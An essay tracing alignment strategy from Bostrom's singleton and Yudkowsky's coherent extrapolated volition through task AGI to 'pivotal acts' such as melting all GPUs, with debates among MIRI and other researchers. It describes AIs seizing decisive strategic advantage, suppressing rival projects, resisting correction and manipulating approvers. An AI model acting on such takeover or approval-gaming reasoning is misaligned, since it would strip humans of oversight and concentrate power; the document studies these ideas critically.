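# The retreat from pivotal acts and singletons, and what it did to the standard for aligned AI

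## How a plan for surviving advanced AI sets the standard the AI must meet

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and not to seize power or cause a catastrophe. The field grew out of worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above, and superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all such work. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might be able to defeat any attempt to correct it, so for more than twenty years people have been proposing plans for surviving its arrival.

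The most explicit early plans relied on one AI, run by one project, that would either govern the future or carry out a single decisive task to stop anyone else from building a dangerous AI. Most alignment researchers have since dropped or rejected both versions. They now put their hopes in AI systems that help with safety research, shared defences, international limits, and judgements about each new model as it appears. How aligned an AI must be depends on what it is for, so giving up on an AI that runs the world does not by itself mean that a merely decent AI will do.

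Suppose an AI drafts contracts for a law firm, and a lawyer reads every draft before it goes out. The firm can tolerate a system that gets one clause in fifty wrong, and the system doesn't need to understand justice. If the same system made decisions that no one could reverse, that error rate would be unacceptable. The standard an AI has to meet, which we can call the plan's success bar, therefore depends on how the plan uses it.

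### Five dimensions of a success bar

Plans that sound equally demanding can differ in at least five ways.

Capability is how powerful the AI is when its alignment has to hold. A plan that uses AI at the level of a good human researcher needs alignment that holds up to that level, while a plan that hands control to a superintelligence needs alignment that holds in an AI whose reasoning its makers cannot follow.

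Breadth of values is the share of human values that the AI has to get right. An AI needs some grasp of human values to cure a disease without killing the patients, but it needs a nearly complete grasp to decide how everyone will live.

Reliability covers how often the AI may fail, how badly, and whether anyone can repair the damage afterwards. The chance of repair matters as much as the failure rate, since a system that errs weekly under a competent supervisor may be safer than one that errs once a century and that nobody can stop.

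The standard also depends on how many systems must meet it (one, or every sufficiently powerful AI that anyone builds) and for how long. More systems or a longer period makes a failure more likely. If each of *n* systems has an independent chance *p* of failing catastrophically, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 1 per cent, a single system has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophic failure, but a hundred such systems have only about a 37 per cent chance of all avoiding it. Raising that to 90 per cent would require reducing each system's chance of failure to roughly one in a thousand. Real systems would not be independent, because those that share a training method would tend to fail together. This makes it more likely than the formula implies that none fails, but it also means that a failure would tend to involve more systems.

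The same formula applies to time if *n* is the number of years and *p* is the yearly risk. The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, from the research group AI Impacts, explains two relevant terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A state risk grows with the time spent in a situation, as the risk from asteroids does for a civilisation that cannot deflect them. A step risk comes from making a transition, and its size does not simply depend on how long the transition takes. Much of the appeal of a single decisive AI is that it would replace an open-ended state risk with one step risk, but that step has to go right.

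### The friendly sovereign and the singleton

The oldest of these plans was to build one superintelligence with the right goals and then let it act. Its chief author was Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) described the goal architecture of a benevolent, or "Friendly", AI. His *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) sketched the steps he had in mind: find the money and the people, solve the technical problems, and launch a superintelligence before anyone else hastily built an AI that could improve itself but did nothing else right.

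People disagree about how far MIRI meant to build a Friendly AI itself. Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, describes building a world-altering Friendly AI as MIRI's plan as late as about 2013, and says he argued against it at the time. Another participant in the discussion, who had been in regular contact with MIRI's researchers for about a decade, remembers the plan as technical research, field-building, and efforts to improve the judgement of people in power. One document from the time fits Dai's memory somewhat better. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky told Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that he had never held out much hope for approaching some random AGI project.

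An AI of this kind, if it worked, would create what the philosopher Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, calls a singleton: a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include preventing any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and effectively controlling the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could also exist without AI, as a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. It need not be monolithic, since a superintelligent singleton might only guarantee security in the background, almost undetected, while its inhabitants went about their separate business.

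Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on coordination. A world with many independent powers at the top may be unable to stop arms races, a scramble for space that burns up resources everyone would prefer to keep, or evolutionary pressures that push society somewhere nobody chose. A singleton can solve such problems because no one is left to defect. But that also makes a bad singleton far worse than a bad state. When a state ruins its economy, rivals overtake it, people emigrate, ideas leak in from abroad, and neighbours may invade. None of this would correct a bad singleton, a risk Bostrom describes as having all the eggs in one basket. Building a singleton out of an AI therefore removes the ordinary ways the world recovers from mistakes, so everyone has to rely on the AI's alignment instead.

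In 2005 Bostrom suggested that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or molecular nanotechnology could use it to keep others from catching up. Later writers used the vocabulary of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Takeoff is the emergence of a superintelligence, and AI Impacts gives his ranges as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. A decisive strategic advantage is a superiority, through technology or other means, large enough for its holder to control most of the universe's resources without anyone's consent.

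The argument depends heavily on speed. If one project is six months ahead of the next and takeoff lasts three days, the leader will have had a superintelligence for nearly half a year before its rival begins its own takeoff. That may be enough time to stop the rival from ever doing so. If takeoff lasts twenty years, the rival stays six months behind throughout, with systems only slightly weaker than the leader's, and domination is much harder to picture. The plan therefore needs a fast takeoff to give the leader a decisive strategic advantage, and the leader must then use that advantage to form a singleton. If any of these steps fails, the result is what Bostrom calls a multipolar outcome, in which no single agent controls most of the resources and the good character of one AI no longer determines much of what happens.

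### What should such an AI want?

Suppose the chain holds, and a project is about to start an AI that nobody will be able to overrule. Someone has to decide what it will pursue. Yudkowsky argued that the programmers should not decide, because they are ordinary people with no claim to a larger vote than anyone else. He repeated the point some years later in *What I Think, If Not Why*, evidently exasperated that readers thought he wanted programmers to impress their personal philosophies on a Friendly AI. He proposed instead that the AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. Bostrom calls this kind of proposal indirect normativity, meaning that people specify a way to find out what humans value and the AI carries it out.

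Yudkowsky explains the idea with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he believes the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Handing him box A would respect his decision without getting him the diamond. Yudkowsky uses the word *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B. Finding Fred's volition here means correcting one fact. In harder cases, the AI has to model what Fred would want if he knew more, thought faster, and were more the person he wishes he were. If Fred plans to kill Steve out of hatred but sincerely holds that hatred never justifies killing, his volition does not include the murder. The AI should also model people as growing and arguing in each other's company, because a Fred who reached all his conclusions alone in a padded cell would differ from Fred as he would really develop.

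Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, means extrapolating everyone's wishes in this way and acting where the results agree. Three rough measures govern how far the AI may trust its extrapolations. Spread is how hard it is to predict what a person would come to want, muddle is how much those wishes contradict each other, and distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. Strength and clarity count as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference of 60 per cent. Extrapolated wishes also justify preventing something more easily than causing it. If unimaginably distant future selves would value cheesecake hugely, for reasons no one alive can follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying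 the cheesecakes that exist. Where people's extrapolated wishes differ, the AI should not intervene. On Arbital, a reference site where Yudkowsky and others wrote up the field's concepts, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, while people would go on disagreeing about pizza toppings.

Yudkowsky intended CEV as an "initial dynamic", a first procedure to determine what procedure humanity would want next, rather than a permanent constitution. Its output might be a different superintelligence, a legislature, or an orderly shutdown. Days after drafting the paper, he removed his rules about compromise and influence from the initial design because he thought an initial dynamic should not begin with steps already taken that are hard to reverse.

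He argues that giving the AI a short list of good principles would not be enough. If human values are a long series of components, *U*₁, *U*₂ and so on up to perhaps *U*₂₄₅, and programmers transfer rough copies of only the first ten, a powerful optimiser will pursue those ten at the expense of the rest. An AI that cares about keeping people from harm but not about liberty will keep them safe in ways they would find horrifying. In a weak system, somebody can notice such an omission and patch it. The danger comes from combining an incomplete list with enough power to push every listed item to its limit, which a sovereign superintelligence does by design.

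### Why this was the highest bar of all

The friendly sovereign needs maximum capability, because it has to be strong enough that no other entity can threaten it or thwart its plans. It reaches that level by rewriting itself, so its goals have to survive every rewrite. In 2004 Yudkowsky thought that keeping a goal fixed through self-modification was relatively straightforward in theory, and that the hard part was framing a goal that would not wipe out the human species if an AI held to it. The AI's goals must also cover all of human value, or it must at least have a dependable method of finding that value.

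Yudkowsky did not demand perfect reliability. He wanted the programmers to aim for it, but wrote that they did not have to get the initial dynamic exactly right at the first attempt. They could tinker with it for years before relying on it. A young Friendly AI that found human volition too chaotic to extrapolate was to call a programmer or shut itself down, so that the attempt would fail visibly and harmlessly. If people would predictably come to regret a rule, the AI was supposed to change it in advance. But these safeguards are all part of the same AI. If the part that detects regret is wrong, nobody outside the AI can point it out. The programmers may revise almost anything as long as the revision mechanism works, and that mechanism has to work the first time the AI acts with real power.

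Testing does not obviously solve this problem. Arbital's contributors warn against an AI project that takes a dozen tries at defining CEV, since the first version to pass would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Letting people inspect the AI's verdicts and send them back also tempts them to bend the future their way, and CEV is supposed to spare its programmers that temptation.

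In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note about a side assumption that he considered potentially fatal to one way of combining many people's wishes, and credited Thomas Cederborg with spotting the flaw. The method is a bargain among delegates, which Bostrom had proposed for weighing rival moral theories. In Bostrom's original version, each delegate has some chance of becoming dictator if the talks fail. Suppose 1 per cent of people prefer to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, the fallback is then worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. That is worse than nothing, so they would concede the entire future to the 1 per cent to avoid it. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might fail to notice such a flaw, "potentially including Eliezer", is not reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

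The remaining difficulty is how long a singleton could last. Bostrom thought one might be "perpetually stable", since surveillance and other security technologies could let it put down every internal challenge. CEV softens this by allowing its own replacement, so only the capacity to revise the rules must last forever.

The plan demands less in one respect, though, because only one system has to be aligned. Other AIs can be badly designed, provided that the aligned one arrives first and keeps them from affecting the outcome. But arriving first means rushing the alignment work, where a hidden flaw would do the most harm.

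### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Handing an AI the future is only one way of using it. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom sorted advanced AIs by how they take part in the world. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously, in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. (He added the tool, an AI that resembles ordinary software more than an agent and has no goals of its own.)

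These labels describe how an AI works and imply little about its power. *Superintelligence 15*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, points out that quite mundane systems also count as sovereigns. Conversely, a genie carrying out a ruler's wishes could found a singleton as surely as a sovereign could. The types differ in who directs the AI. The same post treats oversight and goal-directedness as rough substitutes, since the more people direct a machine, the less it has to direct itself. A plan that uses a genie instead of a sovereign therefore relies less on the AI's values and more on its operators' judgement to succeed. According to Arbital's *Strategic AGI typology*, an autonomous AGI, the site's term for a sovereign, is the hardest class of Friendly AI to build but carries the least moral hazard, meaning the temptation for those in control to misuse it.

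### The move to a task AGI

In the mid-2010s Yudkowsky and MIRI turned towards genies, under the name of task AGI. A task AGI carries out limited tasks set by its operators and has no broad goals of its own. In *Strategic AGI typology*, which he last edited on 30 December 2015, Yudkowsky sorted AIs by the strategic situations they suited. Yudkowsky (2016) wrote that March, in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, that MIRI and related organisations had "recently become more interested" in sponsoring technical work on task AGI. A commenter on Dai's post also remembers an intentional switch around 2016, but is unsure of the year. The change was therefore under way by early 2016, though the dated pages don't establish when it began.

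Yudkowsky's running example is a request to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A safe task AGI paints the cars and stops. It does not fill the reachable universe with tiny pink cars, paint everything in sight to be sure of catching every object that might be a car, or run over people in its way. Its abort button also switches off any machines it has started, and it asks before developing new technology or acquiring resources for the job.

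Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains why a task-directed AI might be easier to align than a sovereign, and its reasons correspond closely to dimensions of the standard for alignment. A task has an end, so the AI does not have to stay aligned indefinitely. The operators can describe what counts as curing cancer safely without describing everything that matters to anyone. The AI can query its users before and during the work, so they have chances to catch misunderstandings. It also needs only as much power as the task takes. In *Limited AGI*, a page he last updated in February 2017, Yudkowsky adds that designers of a limited AI can prefer that it not run a dangerous search at all, whereas designers of an unlimited AI must make sure the search returns the right answer. He also warns that more power is useful for all sorts of goals, so designers would have to repeatedly head off the AI's tendency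 to acquire it. Good limits are also harder to devise than they look, because an AI can often derive a particular ability from more general ones.

Yudkowsky still didn't think the problem was easy, and hoped only to reduce it from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He was also unsure how large that reduction would be. In the comments under the Arbital page, he compared a genie that accepts short-term objectives, acts conservatively and submits its plans for checking with a sovereign running something like CEV. He thought it more likely than not that the sovereign would be a lot harder to build. But he gave some probability to the view that nearly all the difficulty lies in getting an AI to stably do anything one specifies, in which case building the sovereign would add perhaps 1 per cent to the difficulty.

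His opponent there, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, thought that relying on human instructions added little safety and made an AI much less competitive, since a genie that needs a person for every longer-term decision would soon fall behind AIs that do not. He proposed a thought experiment in which someone changes a safe genie so that it consults its human only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the human would have said. The altered genie can fail catastrophically only if the original would have, or if a prediction is wrong. Christiano argued that wrong predictions about people mostly lead to regrettable results that the humans can survive, because even without a subtle theory of value, an AI can predict that a user will not give instructions that get him killed.

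Yudkowsky answered that an AI seeking approval would search for a proposal that a human would mistakenly approve and that would then kill him. He and Christiano disagreed about whether errors about human wishes are random or whether optimisation selects for them. In Christiano's view, narrow and broad values are about equally learnable, which removes much of the reason for preferring a genie. Yudkowsky thought that much of the danger came from breadth, and that reducing it was worth a good deal of inconvenience. Neither had a system on which to test this.

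The timing of the switch is harder to explain than the reasoning behind it. Dai attributes MIRI's retreat from its original plan mainly to new evidence about how hard alignment was. Arbital's page on CEV also argues that such a strange and recursive goal would take unusually long preparation to get right in the first smarter-than-human AI, so a task AGI seemed the wiser first target if AGI was twenty years away or less. The dates do not support linking the switch to growing alarm about the pace of AI. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), it was after the strategy update of August 2016 that senior staff concluded AGI was likely to come sooner than they had thought, and Yudkowsky's page on task AGI is older than that.

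Arbital's contributors still suggest CEV, but as a target for a project's *second* AI, one that everyone could agree on in advance and attempt once the immediate danger had passed. The first AI no longer had to meet as high a standard for capability, breadth or duration, but the plan still called for a single system, and the standard for its alignment within those narrower limits did not fall. When MIRI began to speak of a "minimal aligned AGI", some readers took the phrase to mean an AI with the bare minimum of alignment work behind it. MIRI's *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* corrects this reading and explains that the minimum applied to capabilities.

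The operators had to choose the task, which the sovereign would have done for them, and an ordinary useful task would not be enough. If the AI painted cars or even cured cancer and then stopped, some other project could still build a dangerous superintelligence the following year. The plan needed a task small enough for a limited AI to do safely and large enough to permanently change humanity's prospects. Yudkowsky calls such a task a pivotal act.

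## The pivotal act: one limited task for one aligned AI

In Arbital's *Pivotal act*, Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The time scale excludes ordinary good deeds, most of which leave no trace after that long, but includes actions that determine whether humanity survives. Until late 2021, "pivotal" also covered events that ruin the future, such as the launch of an AI that turns every reachable galaxy into paperclips. The meaning narrowed because researchers kept needing a word for the good events alone. A pivotal act now either secures a good outcome or makes one far more likely.

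According to Raemon (2022), in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, the term dates from 2015 but spread only after 2020, especially after MIRI published a series of debates in 2021. Raemon thought most people had picked it up from context without reading the definition, and were using it for anything that would delay AGI by a few years.

### Why the term is "guarded"

Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a "guarded" term, meaning that he expects people to stretch it and asks them not to. He was partly worried about how grants would be spent. Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". A researcher could propose a paper he knows he can finish, on how self-driving lorries will put drivers out of work. If anyone objects, he can answer that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries find it harder to avoid an AI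 arms race. Each of these claims may be true, but so many other things affect economic growth that the paper would hardly change humanity's chances of survival.

Yudkowsky therefore separates actions that add a little to a large pool from actions that produce something the world would otherwise lack. One of his examples is an AI confined so tightly that it can only output proofs of theorems that people chose beforehand. A computer checks each proof and then deletes it, so all anyone learns is that the theorem has a proof. This machine might be quite safe, and mathematics does help alignment research, but nobody has thought of a theorem whose provability would save the world. (If somebody did, he wrote, MIRI would make the machine a research priority.)

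In another example, an AI can build molecular machines but cannot model human minds in detail. Its operators order it to make a device that scans brains and runs them on a computer. They use the device to upload fifty researchers and run them 10,000 times faster than life, so the researchers get about 27 years to think per calendar day. If a rival is six months behind, they have about 5,000 years. They might still fail to solve alignment. The upload still counts as pivotal, because the uploaded researchers would not exist without it and because the best strategy after it differs completely from the best strategy before it.

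Yudkowsky's other candidates are enhancing human intelligence enough to produce people significantly smarter than anyone alive, and building a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising, ideally only for a time and with acceptable collateral damage. Curing cancer, proving the Riemann Hypothesis (an open problem in mathematics) and making a billion dollars on the stock market do not qualify, because they would leave the alignment problem unchanged. A world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technologies is a borderline case.

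He also compares the future to a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and the other cards are lesser AIs and inventions. The dealer keeps dealing until an ace appears or some card stops the game. If a fraction *r* of the aces is red, the first ace is red with probability *r*, however many other cards come before it. So a card that slows the dealing by 1 per cent changes nothing that matters. A joker that permanently kept any ace from being dealt would matter enormously, though not necessarily for the better. A card that raised the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would be pivotal. One that raised it from 50 to 51 per cent would be very welcome, but Yudkowsky would not call it pivotal.

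Delay alone does not qualify as a pivotal act, because dealing the cards more slowly helps only if somebody uses the time to change the deck. In the discussion under Raemon's post, one defender of the concept granted that a six-year delay would be pivotal if it came with a second plan that was sure to succeed in six years. He preferred acts that allow a delay of any length, since promises to finish something new within a fixed number of years often fail. Another participant's default plan was to delay AGI by ten years and solve alignment in that time, expecting the problem to become easier once people can see what AGI looks like.

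Others would rather drop the concept. One commenter there argued that it draws an artificial line through a continuous range of actions and encourages people to think up heroic ones. He pointed to nuclear power plants, which engineers make safe by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence that keep a failure from spreading. He conceded that commandos storming the control room at Chernobyl might have prevented that disaster, but said that most of the safety in such plants comes from other measures. The defender replied that AGI destroys the world by default, and that general rules about complex systems ignore nearly everything known about this particular one.

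Yudkowsky's metaphor is compatible with the critic's view, since eighty cards that each added one percentage point to the share of red aces would do as much as the single card that takes it from 10 to 90 per cent. The disagreement is about whether eighty such cards exist and whether anyone can play them before the first ace. The critic expected some of them to turn up without much deliberate effort, because developers will want aligned systems for their better performance. Raemon was unsure about the whole framework but thought it usefully forced people to ask whether their plans add up to an exit from the danger, since many that sound helpful do not, even if people carry out all of them at once.

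### The chain of 2017

In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) explained how such an exit might come about. It worked backward from the outcome it wanted, asking at each step what would most likely lead there, until it reached something people could do at the time.

1. *Good long-run outcomes.* Humanity works out the best future it can for all sentient beings and brings it about. MIRI thought that nobody could yet say much about that future, and that anyone who rushed to lock one in would probably make catastrophic mistakes.
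2. *A stable period.* People therefore need time to improve their judgement, and perhaps to solve the full alignment problem for AIs that act autonomously.
3. *An end to the acute risk period.* This is the time during which someone could cause an existential catastrophe by building misaligned AI. Nobody can reflect calmly while it lasts, so ending it comes first.
4. *A risk-mitigating technology.* MIRI thought that several plausible future technologies could end the acute risk period.
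5. *Task-directed AGI that develops the technology.* MIRI expected AGI to arrive before anything else that could do the job. If early AGI could be safe at all, a project could use it to automate a fairly small set of concrete science and engineering tasks.
6. *A minimal aligned AGI.* The project builds an aligned system with only the capabilities that those tasks require.
7. *An adequate project with a lead (7a) that understands its own system (7b).* The project needs secrecy, trustworthy command, enough resources, a commitment to the common good and a habit of putting alignment first, and it must be far enough ahead to spend a substantial amount of time on safety. Its developers must be able to explain what problem each part of the AI's computation is solving, and must check every assumption behind their case that the system is aligned.
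8. *Alignment-conducive designs.* Leading researchers steer early towards kinds of AGI that people can understand and align. MIRI expected that most other kinds would take many years to align after the fact.

Steps 3 to 5 describe a pivotal act, although MIRI did not use the term here. The list sets out the route MIRI thought most likely if things turn out well, which tells us little about how likely a good outcome is. If each of the eight steps had an 80 per cent chance of success once the steps it depends on were in place, the whole chain would succeed only about 17 per cent of the time. MIRI called this its "mainline" scenario and thought that less likely routes deserved some resources too. It also admitted that no existing project met all the conditions in step 7a.

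### What "minimal" was for

The "minimal" in step 6 refers to the AI's capabilities, though some readers had thought it referred to the work on its alignment. Rob Bensinger, who wrote MIRI's correction, explained that developers should over-engineer the system for safety and also give it as few capabilities as possible. Each added capability is one more thing to align and one more way the system can fail.

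In the discussion under *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, a reader asked whether designers who had left one problem unsolved, and expected it to appear only above a certain level of intelligence, could run the system well below that level. The reply was that a project that has to rely much on this with its first AGI is probably in a very bad position, because the AI should fail safely even if it turns out much smarter than its makers intended. An AI that never searches for harmful solutions gives that protection, but one that searches for them and fails only for lack of hardware could become dangerous if it got more. Limiting the AI's intelligence was therefore only a backup to the alignment work in the MIRI plan.

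Another reader asked whether the minimal aligned AGI was a new stage, to be built before the task AGI, which would come before a sovereign. The sequence makes more sense if "minimal aligned AGI" and "task AGI" describe the same system, with "task" referring to how people direct it and "minimal" to how much it can do.

### How much power is enough?

Engineers need to know roughly how large the minimum is, and Yudkowsky estimated it from the time available. He guessed that, in the best case, only a few actors would have AGI for the first three months to two years after it became possible. After that, too many people would have code that would destroy the world if someone turned up its intelligence. So the first actors would have to use their AGI within that time to stop everyone else from doing that, including those who did not want to be stopped.

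Yudkowsky's stock example of a pivotal act is to melt all the GPUs, the chips on which developers train and run most large AI models, with self-replicating nanomachines released into the open air. He did not propose that anyone do this. Every pivotal act he knew of was outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can discuss respectably, so he picked one that he could disown if a listener took offence. He could do so honestly because the example slightly overstates the power a pivotal act requires. Machines hunting for chips all over the world would run into many complications, each needing its own alignment work, and he had an easier act in mind that he did not name.

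The GPU example was a stand-in, used mostly to test alignment methods. Yudkowsky would ask how a proposed method could help align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He thought many proposals failed immediately, because either the resulting system could not do anything so powerful, or a system that could would not be easy to align.

Wei Dai doubts that melting the GPUs would work even on its own terms. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, he argues that everyone would start building new GPUs and the race would restart the next day, and he suspects that the unnamed act has similar problems. If he is right, melting the GPUs once only delays the race. A pivotal act would also have to keep the chips from coming back, or use the delay to improve the odds of a good outcome. That would require a more powerful AI, or require somebody to keep using it for longer.

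Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, recalls that when she suggested using AI to make billions of dollars, the answer was that a pivotal act had to be much bigger than that. Her colleagues also did not believe in a weaker form of nanotechnology that might not require an aligned task AGI. But they thought the first AGI would be so far ahead of everything else that it could be much less efficient than its makers knew how to make it and still succeed. Taylor points out that such a large advantage also implies a massive concentration of power.

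Yudkowsky uses a smaller task to isolate the alignment problem. An AI must place two strawberries, identical at the cellular level but not necessarily the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying a strawberry cell by cell is far beyond present technology, so the AI has to be very capable. Success would show that its makers can direct it at a goal they chose. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down instead of finding reasons to continue. Researchers at MIRI came to call this "strawberry alignment", as opposed to "CEV alignment", the kind a sovereign would need. They considered strawberry alignment vastly easier but more brittle, because it depends heavily on the operators choosing the right tasks and procedures.

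Critics have questioned whether the strawberry task measures what it should. An AI that cared about people might refuse to stop after making the strawberries while nearly two people die every second, so a well-aligned system could fail the test. The instruction to do nothing else is also vague, because making the second strawberry requires taking atoms from somewhere and inventing technology that will change the world a little. These objections suggest that aligning an AI to do the strawberry task could be harder than aligning one to perform a pivotal act. They matter less if the task only illustrates the plan's required combination of great power, a narrow purpose and a willingness to stop.

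### The argument that no weak pivotal act exists

The plan would be far less frightening if an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry it out. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that no such "weak pivotal act" exists.

He started from the premise that other AI projects do not want to be stopped and are about as capable as the project that wants to stop them. If people could stop them without AI, they could do it today. The AI must therefore contribute something its operators could not have worked out for themselves. But if an AI can outthink humans about how to overcome determined human opponents, that ability would make it deadly if it were misaligned, so people would have to rely on its alignment for safety, not on its being too weak to harm them.

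He also argued that the obvious workarounds would fail. In his view, the operators could not rely on checking the AI's plan before carrying it out, because they could foresee all its effects only if the AI knew less about the domain than they did, and such an AI could not have found anything they had missed. Trial and error on the real task was also ruled out, because they would not get a thousand failed attempts at burning all the world's GPUs. Nor could they limit the system to one narrow skill, because useful skills generalise. For example, an AI that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

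Andrew Critch, who dislikes the plan, quotes the passage in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) and says he believes it is correct, although he thinks many actors should share the work of making the world safe. The argument is thus about how much power that work takes, and it leaves open who should hold the power.

Readers have looked for counterexamples. *Why can't we buy a pivotal event* raises the possibility that an AI weak enough to be safe could earn its owner so much money or influence that he could get rid of the dangerous hardware by ordinary means. The idea is stronger than the answer Taylor got about billions of dollars implies, because Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that making an unprecedented fortune would require a dangerous AI. But the money would be hard to spend effectively. Trying to corner the supply of GPUs would drive up the price and lead manufacturers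 to make more, and a government paid not to build AGI might well take the money and build it in secret.

*Is this a pivotal weak act* proposes bacteria that decompose metal. One respondent objected that these bacteria do not really eat iron but live on something else and excrete corrosive chemicals, and that solid metal is not a usable food. The respondent added that bringing down civilisation should not count, because there are already several obvious ways to do that without killing everyone.

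A more serious problem is the inference from "people cannot do this now" to "it takes a mind that outthinks them". People may instead fail because they have too few skilled workers or cannot agree. Governments could enforce a ban on dangerous AI with means they already have, if enough of them wanted to. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, counts an international ban as a pivotal act, and such a ban would need no AI. Yudkowsky judged in 2022 that powerful actors would not all hold back, and that if they did, this would only postpone the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. That may be right, but it is a political forecast, and it could change even if AI capabilities did not. Many copies of a human-level AI could also relieve a shortage of skilled labour, although Yudkowsky would ask what they would make that stopped the other projects.

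His claim therefore rests on a plausible general argument and on the failure of a fairly small group of people, over some years, to find an exception, which is weaker support than an impossibility proof. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) gives the views of eight Google DeepMind researchers on his whole 2022 case. One participant explained in the discussion that their main disagreement was about facts. Most of them thought humanity was unlikely to need a discrete, game-changing action by a small group, in which case it matters much less whether a weak one exists.

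### A coin flip with a billion lives

Yudkowsky asked for little reliability from an AI with this much power. In 2022 he wrote that if an AGI could carry out a pivotal engineering task, he would accept a less than 50 per cent chance that it killed more than a billion people. Read literally, this standard would pass an AGI with a 49 per cent chance of killing everyone on Earth. He would have preferred better odds, but he thought that practically all the difficulty lay in building an AGI that was not almost certain to kill everyone, and that a project which managed that could probably reduce the risk to under 5 per cent with slightly more effort.

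The standard does not require proof. Many people had supposed that MIRI wanted a mathematical guarantee of safety, which was an understandable mistake because MIRI published theorems on logic and decision theory. In the same 2022 text, Yudkowsky said he did not mean "provable" alignment, absolute certainty, or an exact match between a superintelligence's values and human values. A colleague called the idea that proofs were a key part of MIRI's strategy a common misconception, and doubted that anyone would ever prove much about the relevant systems. In step 7b, MIRI asked that developers understand their system well enough to state and check their assumptions, as a good engineer does for a bridge without proving that it can't fall down.

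The same colleague explained why 50 per cent was a sensible threshold by comparing it to a randomised computation, where the hard part is getting a small advantage over chance. If a procedure answers a yes-or-no question correctly 51 per cent of the time, the majority answer from about 13,500 runs will be right about 99 per cent of the time.

A reader came close to exposing a flaw in the comparison when he asked whether two such AGIs, launched in parallel universes with minor random differences, would have only a 25 per cent chance of both ending in disaster. Repetition helps when the errors are independent, but most of the uncertainty about a first AGI is likely to be about whether the method works at all, and in that case both universes would usually have the same outcome. The analogy may still be right about the engineering, since people who have got that far presumably understand a good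 deal, but it does not show that cutting the chance of disaster from 50 per cent to 5 is easy.

The low standard is demanding because it applies to a system able to perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky remarked that a sponge is perfectly safe, but building one does nothing to stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The system must also meet the standard on what he calls the first critical try, the first time an AI runs at a level where misalignment would kill everyone. Developers can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but some problems may appear only in dangerous ones, where a failure would leave no one to try again. He thought that people would find methods that work if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and that with a textbook from a century in the future they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

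The plan required less reliability and a narrower range of values than a friendly sovereign would need. It could accept a risk of failure that no one would accept in an aeroplane, largely because the AI's job was narrower. If an act killed a great many people but left the survivors in charge of a stable world, they could still correct its mistakes, whereas a sovereign with flawed values would go on imposing them. The plan also left much of the long-term work to the AI's operators, who had to keep the world stable until somebody solved the whole problem.

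The required capability fell much less. The AI no longer had to be able to run the future, but it had to be able to overcome the rest of the world's resistance to its task. One aligned system was still enough, and it still had to work the first time.

### Who was supposed to do it?

The 2017 chain refers to "an operationally adequate project" without naming one. At least two readers thought the chain was MIRI's own organisational plan, and Bensinger corrected them in the post where he explained "minimal". He wrote that MIRI was not trying to develop AGI, but was working on step 8 and hoped to help future developers choose designs that people could align.

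The question came up again in 2025, when Wei Dai argued against MIRI's old strategy, which he first described as building a Friendly AI to take over the world in order to reduce existential risk. Habryka objected, and after a discussion with him and Taylor, Dai changed the wording to a "world-altering" Friendly AI. Habryka wrote that there is an enormous difference between trying to take over the world oneself and saying, as he does all the time, that whoever is going to build extremely powerful AI anyway, ideally someone with a great deal of legitimacy, should use it to end the danger. He could not rule out that MIRI had also meant to build such a system, particularly during four or five years when it kept most of its research confidential, but he objected to people treating this as common knowledge.

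Taylor took a position between them. She thought MIRI had at least advised others to think seriously about using aligned AI to take over the world, on the grounds that the world was otherwise doomed. She was unsure how much MIRI expected to do itself, and its secrecy made it hard for anyone to tell how much influence its leaders thought they had. Dai guessed that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most influential person there and the keenest to be personally involved in building a world-altering AI.

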